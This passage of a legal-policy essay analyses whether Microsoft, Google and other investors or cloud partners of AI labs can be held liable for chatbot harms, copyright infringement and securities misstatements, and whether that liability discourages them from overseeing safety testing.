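The bank's claims include negligence and strict product liability, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Under both, it can argue that Microsoft is liable for its own part in bringing a dangerous product to market, so it does not need to show that Microsoft aided and abetted anyone.

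California's product liability law gives that argument some support, because it can reach companies that neither made nor sold the product. In Kasel v. Remington Arms (1972), a shotgun shell made by a Mexican company exploded and injured a hunter. A California appeals court held that Remington could be strictly liable for the shell. Remington owned part of the manufacturer, licensed its trademark to it and had a say over the shells' quality. In Bay Summit v. Shell Oil (1996), another appeals court set out three conditions for this kind of liability. The defendant must have received a direct financial benefit from the product's sale, played a necessary role in bringing it to consumers, and had control over its making or distribution or a substantial ability to influence it.

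The quoted allegations that Microsoft "directly benefited" from GPT-4o, "helped bring [it] to market" and approved its release fit these conditions closely. The first two would be plausible even if Microsoft had never joined a safety board, because it had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. The board matters most for the third. An investor that reviews each model before release gives a plaintiff a good example of its ability to influence distribution, although Microsoft's commercial leverage over OpenAI might be enough to show that ability without the board.

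Microsoft could defend itself against the negligence claim by showing that its reviewers did a competent job with the information they had. If they objected to the shortened testing and OpenAI ignored them, their objections would be good evidence for Microsoft. This defence would help much less against the strict liability claim, which depends on whether the product was defective and whether Microsoft was sufficiently involved in bringing it to market. A thorough review might even make Microsoft look more involved than a cursory one would. Strict liability therefore gives an investor a stronger reason than negligence does to stay off a safety board.

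The strict liability claim also depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product. Strict product liability traditionally covers physical goods, and courts have often treated services and ideas differently. The judge in the Character.AI case had to decide the same question about that company's chatbot.

### The other ChatGPT cases

The second suit against Microsoft came three months after the first. Rita Chesterton, a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her delusions until she had a psychotic break on a family holiday in July 2025. She sued OpenAI, Microsoft, Altman and ten unidentified investors for negligent design, failure to warn and unfair business practices. Her lawyers include Matt Platkin, New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) describes Microsoft's $13 billion investment,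 its use of OpenAI's models across its own products and its representation on the joint safety board. Microsoft declined to comment on this suit too.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. Their law firm, Edelson PC, also represents the Adams estate. Their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, does not name Microsoft as a defendant. It names "John Doe Investors 1-10", placeholders that the lawyers will replace if they can identify those responsible. The complaint alleges that these investors "directed or pressured OpenAI to accelerate" the release of GPT-4o to meet financial or competitive goals, knowing this would mean shortening the safety tests and overriding advice to wait.

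OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and blames the boy's misuse of ChatGPT, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. It also argues that the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help. The investors have not responded because nobody has identified them yet.

Staying out of safety reviews would not protect an investor from the Raines' accusation. The Raines accuse investors of using their influence to make OpenAI move faster, which an investor can do in a phone call without any contractual right. An investor with a seat on a safety board might be better able to defend itself if the board's records showed that it had asked for more testing. But the records could hurt it badly if they showed that it knew the tests were incomplete and still pressed for a release.

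Most of the families suing OpenAI have not sued Microsoft. In the Carrier case, the mother of a 24-year-old web developer sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Her lawyers describe Microsoft's investments and stake in OpenAI, and the computing power OpenAI used to build and run GPT-4o, but they do not sue Microsoft. They write that they chose the defendants who "played the most direct and tangible roles" in the product that caused the death.

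The lawyers may have left Microsoft out for tactical reasons, since it would bring another large legal team into the case and OpenAI can probably pay whatever a jury awards for one death. Still, the Carrier case suggests that these lawyers did not think an investment and a cloud contract were reason enough to sue. It is weaker evidence about the effect of sitting on a safety board, because Microsoft had a place on the board in both this case and Adams's, and only some of the lawyers used that role in their arguments.

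In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 12 of these cases, including Adams's and Raine's, in a coordinated California proceeding, JCCP 5431. OpenAI and Altman supported the grouping, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), stayed all 12 cases until the court system assigned a trial judge. The stay also stopped challenges to the pleadings, in which Microsoft could argue that the bank's allegations, even if true, would not make it liable.

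By late July the trial judge had begun to plan the litigation. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that about two dozen suits were pending and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more. No reported ruling had yet addressed whether the claims against Microsoft were legally sound. A federal court might decide some of the shared questions about GPT-4o first. Soelberg's own estate has sued there over his suicide, and in April a federal judge refused to pause that case while the state courts handled the litigation over his mother's killing.

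The sums at stake so far are small for a company of Microsoft's size. Redmond reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed Meta and Google for her addiction to social media. Fifty such awards would total $300 million, or about 0.2% of the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which was $135 billion in late 2025. Juries might award more for a death, and punitive damages could raise the total substantially, but OpenAI could also pay some or all of it. Microsoft has more reason to worry about the legal rule a court might adopt, because a plaintiff could use it after a much larger disaster.

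### Musk's claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI break its promises

The only one of these claims against Microsoft to reach trial was Musk's, which was not about chatbot safety. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had violated a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit research lab into a largely commercial company, and he accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting them.

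Microsoft failed to end the claim before trial, as Burnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The judge decided that a jury should consider whether Microsoft actually knew of the alleged breach, but she rejected a separate claim that OpenAI's restructuring had unjustly enriched Microsoft.

After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit, so it never reached the question of Microsoft's knowledge. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Microsoft welcomed the decision and said the facts and the timeline had "long been clear".

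The claims failed on timing, so the case does little to clarify what counts as aiding and abetting by an investor. It does show that a dispute over knowledge can be expensive. What a company knew is a question of fact, which a judge often cannot settle before trial, and Microsoft had to defend itself in court for three weeks against a claim that turned out to be years too late. A lawyer might reasonably warn an investor that every report it receives from a lab could become evidence in such a dispute. But Musk's claim was about a corporate restructuring, so refusing to look at safety tests would not have prevented it.

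### Google and Character.AI

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed conversational AI at Google and left in 2021 after Google declined to release their chatbot to the public. Their start-up let users talk to chatbots that played fictional characters, and it ran on Google's cloud. In August 2024 Google paid for a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's language models and rehired the founders and part of their research team. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $2.7 billion. Google has said it took no ownership stake.

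Two months later, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Her lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, later told a California court that hers was the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. The licensing deal cannot have contributed to Setzer's death because it came about six months afterwards, so Garcia had to rely mainly on what Google had done earlier.

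One of Garcia's theories treated Google as the maker of a component. Under the usual American rule, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component is defective and causes harm. It may also be liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the finished product and the combination made the product defective. Garcia argued that Character.AI's language model came out of its founders' work at Google, and that Google had contributed money, staff and technology to its development.

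Her other theory was aiding and abetting. She argued that Google knew the technology was dangerous because its own employees had raised concerns before the founders left, and that it then supplied the computing power and services Character.AI needed to operate. Google replied that the two companies were entirely separate, and that it had not created, designed or managed Character.AI's app or any part of it.

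In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case against Character.AI, its founders and Google, as Garcia's lawyers announced in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. Conway found that Garcia had plausibly alleged both that Google was a component manufacturer and that it had aided and abetted Character.AI. According to Tech Justice Law, the allegations of significant assistance and actual knowledge were sufficient for the aiding and abetting claim.

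Conway also treated the app as a product, though only for some purposes. Her ruling, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, let Garcia bring strict liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas or expressions in the chatbots' messages. California's courts do not have to follow a federal trial judge in Florida. If they adopt the same distinction, Adams's estate would probably have to show that the design of ChatGPT was defective, and could not rely only on what the chatbot told Soelberg.

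Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which requires a judge to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. She did not find that Google knew Character.AI was dangerous or that its help contributed to Setzer's death. No jury will decide either question in Garcia's case, because in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, along with families who had sued in other states. They did not disclose the terms, so it is impossible to tell whether or how much Google paid, or how strong it thought the claims were.

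### Whether less oversight would have kept them out of court

Garcia's case against Google weakens the theory that partners can protect themselves by declining oversight. Her lawyers relied on the technology and computing power Google had supplied and on what Google had learned from its own research, not on Google approving a release or holding a seat on Character.AI's board. If Character.AI had offered Google a right to inspect its safety tests and Google had refused, Garcia could have made almost the same case.

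She might even have had a stronger one. Google's lawyers could argue that supplying cloud services to a start-up is an ordinary business activity, like the services of the social-media companies that the Supreme Court protected in Taamneh. But a supplier that knows of a specific danger and turns down a chance to check whether its customer has dealt with it does not look like an innocent bystander. A jury might well take the refusal as a sign that Google expected to find something wrong.

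The ruling could still discourage companies from investigating and recording safety concerns. Garcia used the concerns of Google's own employees as evidence against the company, and lawyers might mistakenly advise other developers to write down fewer such concerns or avoid research that might produce them. This would be a poor way to reduce liability if the danger were obvious anyway, but the temptation exists, and it affects a company's internal research as well as its oversight of others.

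The case against Microsoft gives the theory more support. Microsoft's alleged approval of GPT-4o is central to the bank's claims, and Microsoft could not have given it without some role in reviewing the model. Without that role, the bank would have had to rely on Microsoft's money, computing power and commercial influence. The Carrier family's lawyers described the same investment and cloud services but decided not to sue Microsoft. Some of them had sued Google over Character.AI, so they were willing to sue a large technology company when they thought they had a good claim.

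Leaving the board would have helped Microsoft only if it had also stayed out of OpenAI's other decisions about the release. The Raines accuse investors of pushing for speed, and Microsoft had obvious commercial reasons to want new models quickly. Microsoft also put OpenAI's models into Bing and its AI assistant, Copilot, so it had to test whether they were safe or risk being negligent towards its own customers. A venture capital fund that owned shares in OpenAI but sold no AI products could stay ignorant much more easily.

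The bank alleges that Microsoft knew the testing was inadequate and approved the model anyway. If a court holds Microsoft liable for that decision, an investor could respond by reviewing models properly and refusing to approve those that OpenAI had not tested enough. If the court instead relies mainly on Microsoft's ability to influence the release, careful review offers less protection, and investors have more reason to avoid safety boards.

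The Adams case could lead lawyers to expect a higher chance of liability for an investor with an oversight right, which would widen the gap in the worked example. Garcia's case could narrow the gap by raising the expected chance of liability for cloud partners that know of a danger but have no such right. Neither lawsuit provides the real figures, because Garcia's has settled and the court in the Adams case has not ruled on Microsoft. For now, an investor's lawyers could cite the Adams case as a reason to stay off a safety board, and the investor's engineers could answer that Google had no such role and still settled.

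## Copyright: the investors behind Napster and Veoh, and the internet provider Cox

No court has decided whether Microsoft must pay for harm that ChatGPT caused, but judges ruled years ago on a similar question about investors in internet companies. Record companies sued the backers of Napster, where people swapped music, and of Veoh, a video-sharing site, over copyright infringement on those services. Courts let the case against Napster's backers proceed but dismissed the one against Veoh's. In March 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder to sue a company that merely supplies an infringer. These cases are good evidence of how much an investor or supplier can know and control before a court holds it responsible, though copyright law won't settle who pays after an AI disaster.

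### The department store and the bootleg records

Vicarious liability in copyright requires both a right and ability to supervise and a direct financial benefit. These two conditions come from a lawsuit involving the H. L. Green chain of department stores. The Jalen Amusement Company ran the record departments in 23 of the stores and sold bootleg copies of hit songs. Green did not know they were bootlegs. When the songs' owners sued, the trial judge held Jalen liable but dismissed the claim against Green.

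Kaufman (1963), writing for the appeals court in *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H. L. Green Company*, held Green liable too. Green's contracts required Jalen's staff to obey Green's rules and let Green dismiss any of them, so it had the power to supervise. It also kept 10% or 12% of the price of every record, bootleg or genuine. Kaufman thought Green was more like the dance hall owners in earlier cases than the landlords. A dance hall owner is liable when a band plays songs without permission, even if the owner didn't know what the band would play, because the music brings in customers. A landlord is not liable for a tenant's infringement if the landlord charges a fixed rent, does not supervise the tenant and knows nothing of the infringement.

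He wrote that Green "has the power to police carefully the conduct of its concessionaire" and that liability would "simply encourage it to do so". Otherwise, he feared, large stores might set up "dummy" concessions, ignore their infringement and keep the profits. He also preferred that Green, rather than the songs' owners, bear the loss if Jalen became insolvent. Two decades later, Shavell made the same argument for having a second party who could pay.

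This reasoning works well for a company that already has the power to supervise. Green was liable for the bootlegs whether or not it looked for them, so it could only gain by finding them. But a store still drafting its contract, like the investor in the opening example, could leave the concession's staff and stock entirely to the tenant. A plaintiff would then struggle to prove a right to supervise, even if the store took a share of sales.

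Stores could also protect themselves without inspecting anything. Green's contract already made Jalen responsible for any claims. Kaufman quotes a 1957 report in Variety, the entertainment newspaper, that many retailers responded to an earlier ruling by refusing to stock any company's records without a guarantee against such claims. Liability evidently changed the retailers' contracts quickly, but they asked for a promise of payment rather than a right to inspect.

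### Napster's backers

The venture capital firm Hummer Winblad invested $13 million in Napster in 2000, and the German media company Bertelsmann lent it $85 million starting late that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defunct Napster’s Saga Back in Court*. Courts held Napster liable for its users' infringement, and it went bankrupt. Record companies and songwriters then sued the two backers for billions of dollars.

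In July 2004 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused to dismiss the claims. Ropes & Gray's *Investors Face Potential Liability for Napster’s Copyright Infringement* (2004) explains that she had earlier rejected claims of "tertiary infringement", which means helping a company that itself only helps infringers, so financing Napster would not have been enough. But the plaintiffs alleged that the backers had taken over the company and directed the infringement themselves. Hummer Winblad's partners allegedly controlled the board, and one was also Napster's chief executive. Bertelsmann was allegedly Napster's only remaining source of money, and it set up an internal task force to decide whether the service should continue.

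Patel did not say how much control an investor needs before it becomes liable. She also did not discuss limited liability, because the plaintiffs accused the backers of violating copyright law themselves. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises investment funds, told its clients to assume that "exercise of control may expose them to more risk" than they had thought. The investor's lawyers in the opening example gave similar advice, but they warned against even acquiring control.

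### Veoh's investors

Universal Music Group (UMG) sued Veoh in 2007 and a year later added three of Veoh's investors as defendants: Shelter Capital, Spark Capital and Tornante, the company of former Disney chief executive Michael Eisner. Together the investors held three of the five seats on Veoh's board. UMG alleged that they had used their control of the board to remove pornography from the site but not pirated music and video.

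Judge Howard Matz of the US District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the claims against Veoh's investors in February 2009 (*UMG Recordings, Inc., et al. v. Veoh Networks Inc., et al*). He called the allegations about the investors' decisions "plain vanilla" descriptions of what directors do. If such decisions were enough for liability, almost any investor with a board seat could be liable for what its company did.

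UMG tried again with evidence from the investors' emails and notes, which the US District Court for the Central District of California summarized in a second order that May. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban had told Eisner that Veoh was showing full-length movies and warned him to be careful. When Disney's chairman complained about hundreds of Disney videos, Eisner told Veoh to remove them, and they were gone within an hour. One Tornante employee called some pirated CNN footage good news because it was "driving traffic". UMG argued that the investors knew about the piracy, could stop it and hoped to profit from it.

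UMG also used another investor's precaution against Shelter, Spark and Tornante. It alleged that Time Warner, which had no seat on the board, had refused to invest in July 2007 unless Veoh promised to start filtering out copyrighted material within 90 days. UMG argued that the three investors could have demanded the same, since they had invested more.

Matz dismissed the claims for good. He held that investors have no duty to make a company filter its content, and that providing money is not providing the means of infringement. He also saw no direct financial benefit, because the investors would profit only if they sold their shares, which was too remote and speculative. He gave little weight to UMG's complaint that the board had discussed copyright, writing that UMG would probably have accused the board of neglecting its duties if it had not.

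Time Warner did almost exactly what the engineers in the opening example wanted their company to do. It used its money to obtain a contractual safeguard, and UMG did not name it as a defendant. This is some evidence that an investor can impose one precaution without taking on responsibility for the whole company. But Time Warner owned many copyrights itself, so UMG may have seen it as an ally.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital Partners* (2013), but for a narrower reason. Each investor controlled only its own board seat, and UMG had not alleged that the three agreed to act together. Without such an agreement, none of them had enough power over Veoh to supervise its users. The judges worried that plaintiffs could otherwise sue any group of directors who together made up a majority.

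### Why Napster's backers had to defend themselves and Veoh's did not

Both groups of investors allegedly knew about the infringement, so knowledge does not explain the different results. Each of Napster's backers allegedly had power over the company, while none of Veoh's several investors could control it alone. Bertelsmann also decided to keep Napster running after a court had found that the service was infringing. Matz put particular weight on Patel's observation that Napster's backers had allegedly "specifically ordered" the infringing activity. Veoh's investors had at most failed to prevent it.

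This suggests that an investor's liability depends a good deal on how it uses its power. If an investor with a right to delay a model's release reads the safety tests and asks for more time, it does the opposite of what the plaintiffs accused Bertelsmann of doing. It looks much more like Bertelsmann if it reads alarming tests and tells the lab to go ahead. The Adams estate describes Microsoft's approval of GPT-4o in that way.

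The Ninth Circuit's reasoning offers less protection to an investor that wants an effective oversight right. Holding one of Veoh's five board seats was safe because one seat cannot stop anything by itself. A contractual right to delay a release works without anyone else's vote, so a plaintiff could argue that its holder had the individual control that Veoh's investors lacked. Joint oversight has a similar problem. If Amazon and Google agreed to review Anthropic's models together, a plaintiff could point to the kind of agreement that UMG failed to allege, so each company is safer acting alone or doing nothing.

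Strategic investors may also meet the financial benefit test for liability more easily than venture capital funds do. Matz protected investors who were waiting to sell their shares, though the Ninth Circuit did not rule on that point. A cloud partner that receives a share of a lab's revenue is paid more like Green, which took a percentage of every sale.

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit warned that investors might hesitate to fund companies like Veoh if copyright law protected the companies but not their backers. It did not discuss whether investors might instead fund the companies but decline board seats.

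### Suppliers who know: Taamneh and Cox

Plaintiffs can also sue a cloud partner as a supplier, whether or not it owns shares in the lab. The Supreme Court has ruled for suppliers twice in recent years. In the first case, Twitter v. Taamneh, relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting ISIS. The Court found that the companies had only failed to act, and it stressed that they had treated ISIS like any other user and that their connection to the attack was remote.

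A frontier lab's cloud partner would benefit only in part from the distinction between helping a wrongdoer and failing to stop one. A company that builds computers for one lab, invests in it and sells its models has a much closer relationship with its customer than Twitter had with any user.

The second case was about Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers illegally downloaded music. In two years, Cox received at least 163,148 infringement notices and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Cox also sent warnings and suspended some accounts. Sony and other music companies sued, and a jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded them $1 billion.

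The vicarious claim against Cox failed on appeal. The Congressional Research Service explains that Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online, so it did not profit directly from their infringement. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision and considered only contributory liability.

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox on the contributory infringement claim as well, in the opinion by Justice Thomas that confined contributory liability to inducement and services tailored to infringement. A supplier induces infringement by actively encouraging it, as Grokster did when it marketed its file-sharing software to Napster's users. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use. Cox had neither encouraged infringement nor sold such a service, and the Court held that it was not liable merely because it kept serving subscribers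 it knew were infringing.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but objected to limiting liability to these two categories. The Court's earlier cases had left room for others, such as aiding and abetting. She also thought the ruling undermined a 1998 law that protects internet providers from copyright claims if, among other things, they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability", she wrote, so they have little reason to keep meeting the law's conditions.

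### What a cloud partner now has to fear from watching

Before Cox, a company's own precautions could help a plaintiff show that it knew about infringement. Music publishers sued Anthropic because its chatbot, Claude, gave users copyrighted lyrics. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the court let their contributory claim proceed based on allegations about Anthropic's "guardrails", which are measures meant to stop a model from producing unwanted material. A company that has installed guardrails can hardly deny that it knew of the problem. Cox greatly reduces this legal risk of monitoring for infringement, because a plaintiff now needs evidence of intent.

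The Cox ruling also reduces the incentive to watch for infringement. Textbook publishers are suing Google over advertisements for counterfeit books. After Cox, Google dropped its defence under the 1998 law, and the judge decided that the publishers therefore no longer needed to see evidence of how it had complied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026). This suggests that a good compliance record now helps a company less in court, as Sotomayor predicted, though it does not prove that Google has stopped responding to complaints.

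Six days after the Cox decision, a federal judge in California read it less broadly and let a photographer's claims against Twitter go ahead. The photographer had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about his pictures, and Twitter allegedly ignored all of them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), the judge distinguished the earlier case because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Other courts may well disagree, since the Supreme Court also rejected liability for knowing of infringement and doing too little about it. Even if the California ruling survives, a supplier could perhaps satisfy it by sending a few warning letters.

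Cox did not change the test for vicarious liability. This table roughly shows how strong a copyright claim against a cloud partner would be in different situations.

| The cloud partner's position | Contributory claim before Cox | Contributory claim after Cox | Vicarious claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows of infringement but cannot stop it | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Knows, can stop it and charges a flat fee | Strong | Weak | Weak |
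| Knows, can stop it and takes a share of sales | Strong | Weak | Possible |
| Does not know, but can stop it and takes a share of sales | Weak | Weak | Possible |
| Supplies a tool that is useful only for infringement | Strong | Strong | Depends on its control and how it earns money |

A cloud partner can now monitor what a lab is doing with much less fear of a contributory claim. But if it shares in the lab's sales, a right to stop the lab may still expose it to a vicarious claim, even if it never monitors the lab. Its lawyers might therefore accept a right to information but refuse a veto. They could also recommend a flat fee instead of a share of sales, which would weaken the vicarious claim without reducing oversight, but a strategic investor usually wants to earn more as the lab grows.

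A cloud partner's willingness to oversee a lab depends on what else it has at stake. In the worked example, the investor accepted oversight when its chance of liability was the same whether or not it oversaw the lab, because it wanted to protect its shares. A partner that only rents out computers has no shares to protect. The Cox decision removes a reason for such a partner to avoid oversight, but the partner still has very little reason to take it on.

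### Nvidia and Microsoft after Cox

A case against Nvidia shows how courts now treat control and intent separately. Three authors allege that the company gave customers scripts (small programs) for downloading and preparing a training dataset that included pirated books. In May 2026 a federal judge let their contributory infringement claim continue. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that Nvidia's wider software has many lawful uses, but the plaintiffs alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. Distributing the scripts could also count as inducement, even without advertising.

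The judge dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the authors to try again. Nvidia controlled its own tools, but the authors had not shown that it had a legal right or practical ability to stop customers from using pirated books, or that the books attracted customers. Nvidia's lack of control over its customers therefore protected it, as the lawyers in the opening example would have predicted. A cloud partner that runs the lab's servers might find it harder to use this defence, because the judge contrasted Nvidia with a company that could block its users' access. If practical ability is enough, refusing a contractual right to stop the lab will not help a partner that could switch the servers off.

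The New York Times had accused both OpenAI and Microsoft of contributory infringement. In June 2026 it dropped its claim against OpenAI and proposed a new one against Microsoft, alleging that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI to help it infringe (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026).

In August, Judge Sidney Stein refused to allow the new claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes his finding that the Times and the Daily News had not shown good cause for adding it so late. They could have accused Microsoft of inducement or of tailoring its service to infringement before the Cox ruling, and adding the claim now would have meant reopening the search for evidence about Microsoft's intent. He therefore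 did not decide whether a supercomputer built for one lab could make its builder liable.

A group of book authors in the same litigation refused to drop their contributory claim. They allege that Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and designed, built and maintained the "bespoke" supercomputer on which OpenAI trained its models. They also allege that Microsoft would have learned from this technical work that the training data included pirated books. In September, Microsoft (2026) asked Stein to dismiss the claim, arguing that it had tailored the computer to training, not to infringement. The authors' own complaint says OpenAI could have trained its models on licensed or out-of-copyright books, and it could have used the same computer.

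Microsoft has the stronger argument. The authors describe it as a close partner that knew a good deal, which might have been enough before Cox. Now they need evidence that Microsoft encouraged the copying or that the computer was useful for little else. The music publishers suing Anthropic have tried to get around this problem by moving the contributory claim in their second lawsuit from the company to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another founder, Benjamin Mann, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court’s decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026). They rely partly on the two men's testimony in an earlier case about pirated books. A claim of that kind would be hard to make against an outside investor that had never discussed how to obtain the data.

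Microsoft's argument would not help it much against the Adams estate, because Cox is a ruling about copyright, and a negligence claim can depend on what Microsoft knew, or should have known, about the dangers of GPT-4o. A lawyer could now tell an investor that reading a lab's reports on its training data is fairly safe, but could not say the same about reports on its safety tests.

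## Securities law: liability for controlling persons and the good-faith defence

A lab that sells shares to the public must describe its business truthfully, and buyers it misleads about the safety of its models may be able to sue. American securities law also lets them sue whoever controls the lab. Unlike the copyright rules, it gives the controlling person a defence, which some courts grant only to those who properly supervised the company. An investor that oversees a lab diligently could therefore be safer from liability than one that has the same power and does not use it.

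These rules cover misstatements to investors, not injuries to the public. Suzanne Adams's estate could not use them against Microsoft, because it is suing over a death. But a single disaster could lead to both kinds of lawsuit. If a model did great harm and the lab's share price collapsed, shareholders might argue that the lab had misled them about its safety tests.

### Who counts as a controlling person

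The Securities Act of 1933 covers sales of new shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 mainly covers later trading. Both make a controlling person jointly and severally liable with the company it controls, so a plaintiff can seek the whole sum from either the controlling person or the company.

Section 15 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Liability of controlling persons* in the U.S. Code) makes those who control a company liable along with it for a false registration statement, the document it files before selling shares, or for an unlawful sale or misleading prospectus. Control can come through stock ownership, agency "or otherwise", and several investors can share it by agreement. A controlling person is not liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable ground to believe, the facts that made the company liable.

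Section 20(a) of the 1934 Act, titled *Liability of controlling persons and persons who aid and abet violations* in the U.S. Code, makes a controlling person liable for any violation of that Act by someone it controls, unless it acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. The usual violation is securities fraud under Rule 10b-5, which requires a knowing or reckless misstatement.

Neither statute defines control. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces both, defines it as the power to direct a company's "management and policies" through votes, contract or other means. *Controlling the Controllers* (Graves, 2024) explains that courts in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, require actual control; substantial influence is not enough. It also quotes one of the 1934 Act's drafters, who said section 20(a) was meant to stop people evading the law by "organizing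 dummies" to break it for them. Kaufman had the same concern about department stores and their record concessions.

A lender can have a good deal of power over one transaction without controlling the company. In the Ninth Circuit's *Paracor Finance, Inc. v. General Elec. Capital Corp* (1996), GE Capital lent $53 million for the takeover of Casablanca, a ceiling-fan maker, on condition that Casablanca immediately sell $27 million of high-risk bonds. GE Capital also chose the lead investor and helped negotiate the terms. Casablanca soon defaulted, and the bond buyers sued GE Capital as a controlling person.

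The claim failed. In the first version of the opinion, which Justia reprints, the judges acknowledged GE Capital's "strong hand" in the bond sale but asked whether it controlled Casablanca's management and policies in general. They found no evidence that GE Capital influenced Casablanca's daily business. They also cited the earlier case Metge v. Baehler, in which a bank was not a controlling person even though it was a company's main lender and held 17% to 18% of that company's stock.

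### Whether the plaintiff must prove fault

Courts disagree about what a plaintiff must prove besides control. The leading case for plaintiffs is the Ninth Circuit's *Hollinger v. Titan Capital Corp* (1990). Emil Wilkowski, a salesman registered with the brokerage firm Titan, stole money that four clients had given him to invest. Titan had learned soon after taking him on that he had omitted an 11-year-old forgery conviction from his application, but let him stay.

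Titan argued that Wilkowski was an independent contractor and that it had played no part in his thefts. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that a brokerage controls its salesmen, including those hired as independent contractors, because it can cut off their access to the market and the law requires it to supervise them. Titan had to prove its own good faith, without the plaintiffs first having to prove it was at fault. The court sent the case back so that a jury could consider whether Titan's supervision had been adequate.

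Wilkowski worked from the office of another firm, Painter, which was not a brokerage. Painter escaped liability because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it had power over what he did with their money. Titan's duty to supervise therefore mattered, and a lab's investors have no comparable duty under securities law. But as Graves shows, later cases extended the rule on proving fault to controlling persons outside the brokerage industry.

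In the Second Circuit, a plaintiff must also prove "culpable participation", meaning that the controlling person shared the blame for the fraud. Trial judges there have generally required at least recklessness, which can include ignoring obvious signs of fraud or failing to check information that the defendant had a duty to monitor. The Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, also requires "something besides control", in the words of its 1975 opinion in *Rochez Brothers Inc v. R Rhoades*.

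This extra requirement can decide a case. In the Third Circuit's *Barry Belmont v. MB Investment Partners, Inc* (2013), an officer of an investment firm ran a Ponzi scheme through his own hedge fund. The firm had accepted compliance reports from him that left out how the fund operated. JD Supra reports that these "sloppy compliance practices" did not make the firm liable as a controlling person, though the plaintiffs could still pursue other claims against it. In the Ninth Circuit, the firm would have had to prove that its supervision was reasonable, and it would probably have lost.

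This requirement can protect a company's owner. In *Meridian Horizon Fund, LP et al v. Tremont Group Holdings, Inc* (S.D.N.Y. 2012), investors in funds that had put money with the fraudster Bernard Madoff sued Oppenheimer, which owned the funds' manager. The investors effectively conceded that their complaint was inadequate if they had to allege culpable participation, and the judge read the Second Circuit's precedents as requiring it.

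The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and several neighboring states, agreed with the Ninth in a 1998 decision. Shareholders of a large company can often choose between courts, so a lab's investor can't assume the more lenient rule will apply.

### Supervision as a defence

In the Ninth Circuit, a controlling person cannot prove good faith just by showing that it had written rules. *Hollinger* requires a brokerage to have "maintained and enforced a reasonable and proper system of supervision". Graves notes that the Second Circuit used the same words in a 1996 case against First Jersey Securities, whose compliance efforts the court agreed were "more cosmetic than real". Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *18.11 Securities—Good Faith Defense to Controlling Person Liability* (2024), a defendant can prove good faith "only" with such a supervisory system, and this requirement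 is not limited to brokerages.

The instruction would require an investor that controls a lab to exercise something like the oversight the engineers in the opening example wanted. The investor would need to see the safety tests, compare them with what the lab tells shareholders and insist on corrections. Its records of doing so would be its best evidence in court, whereas in the Adams case such records could count against Microsoft.

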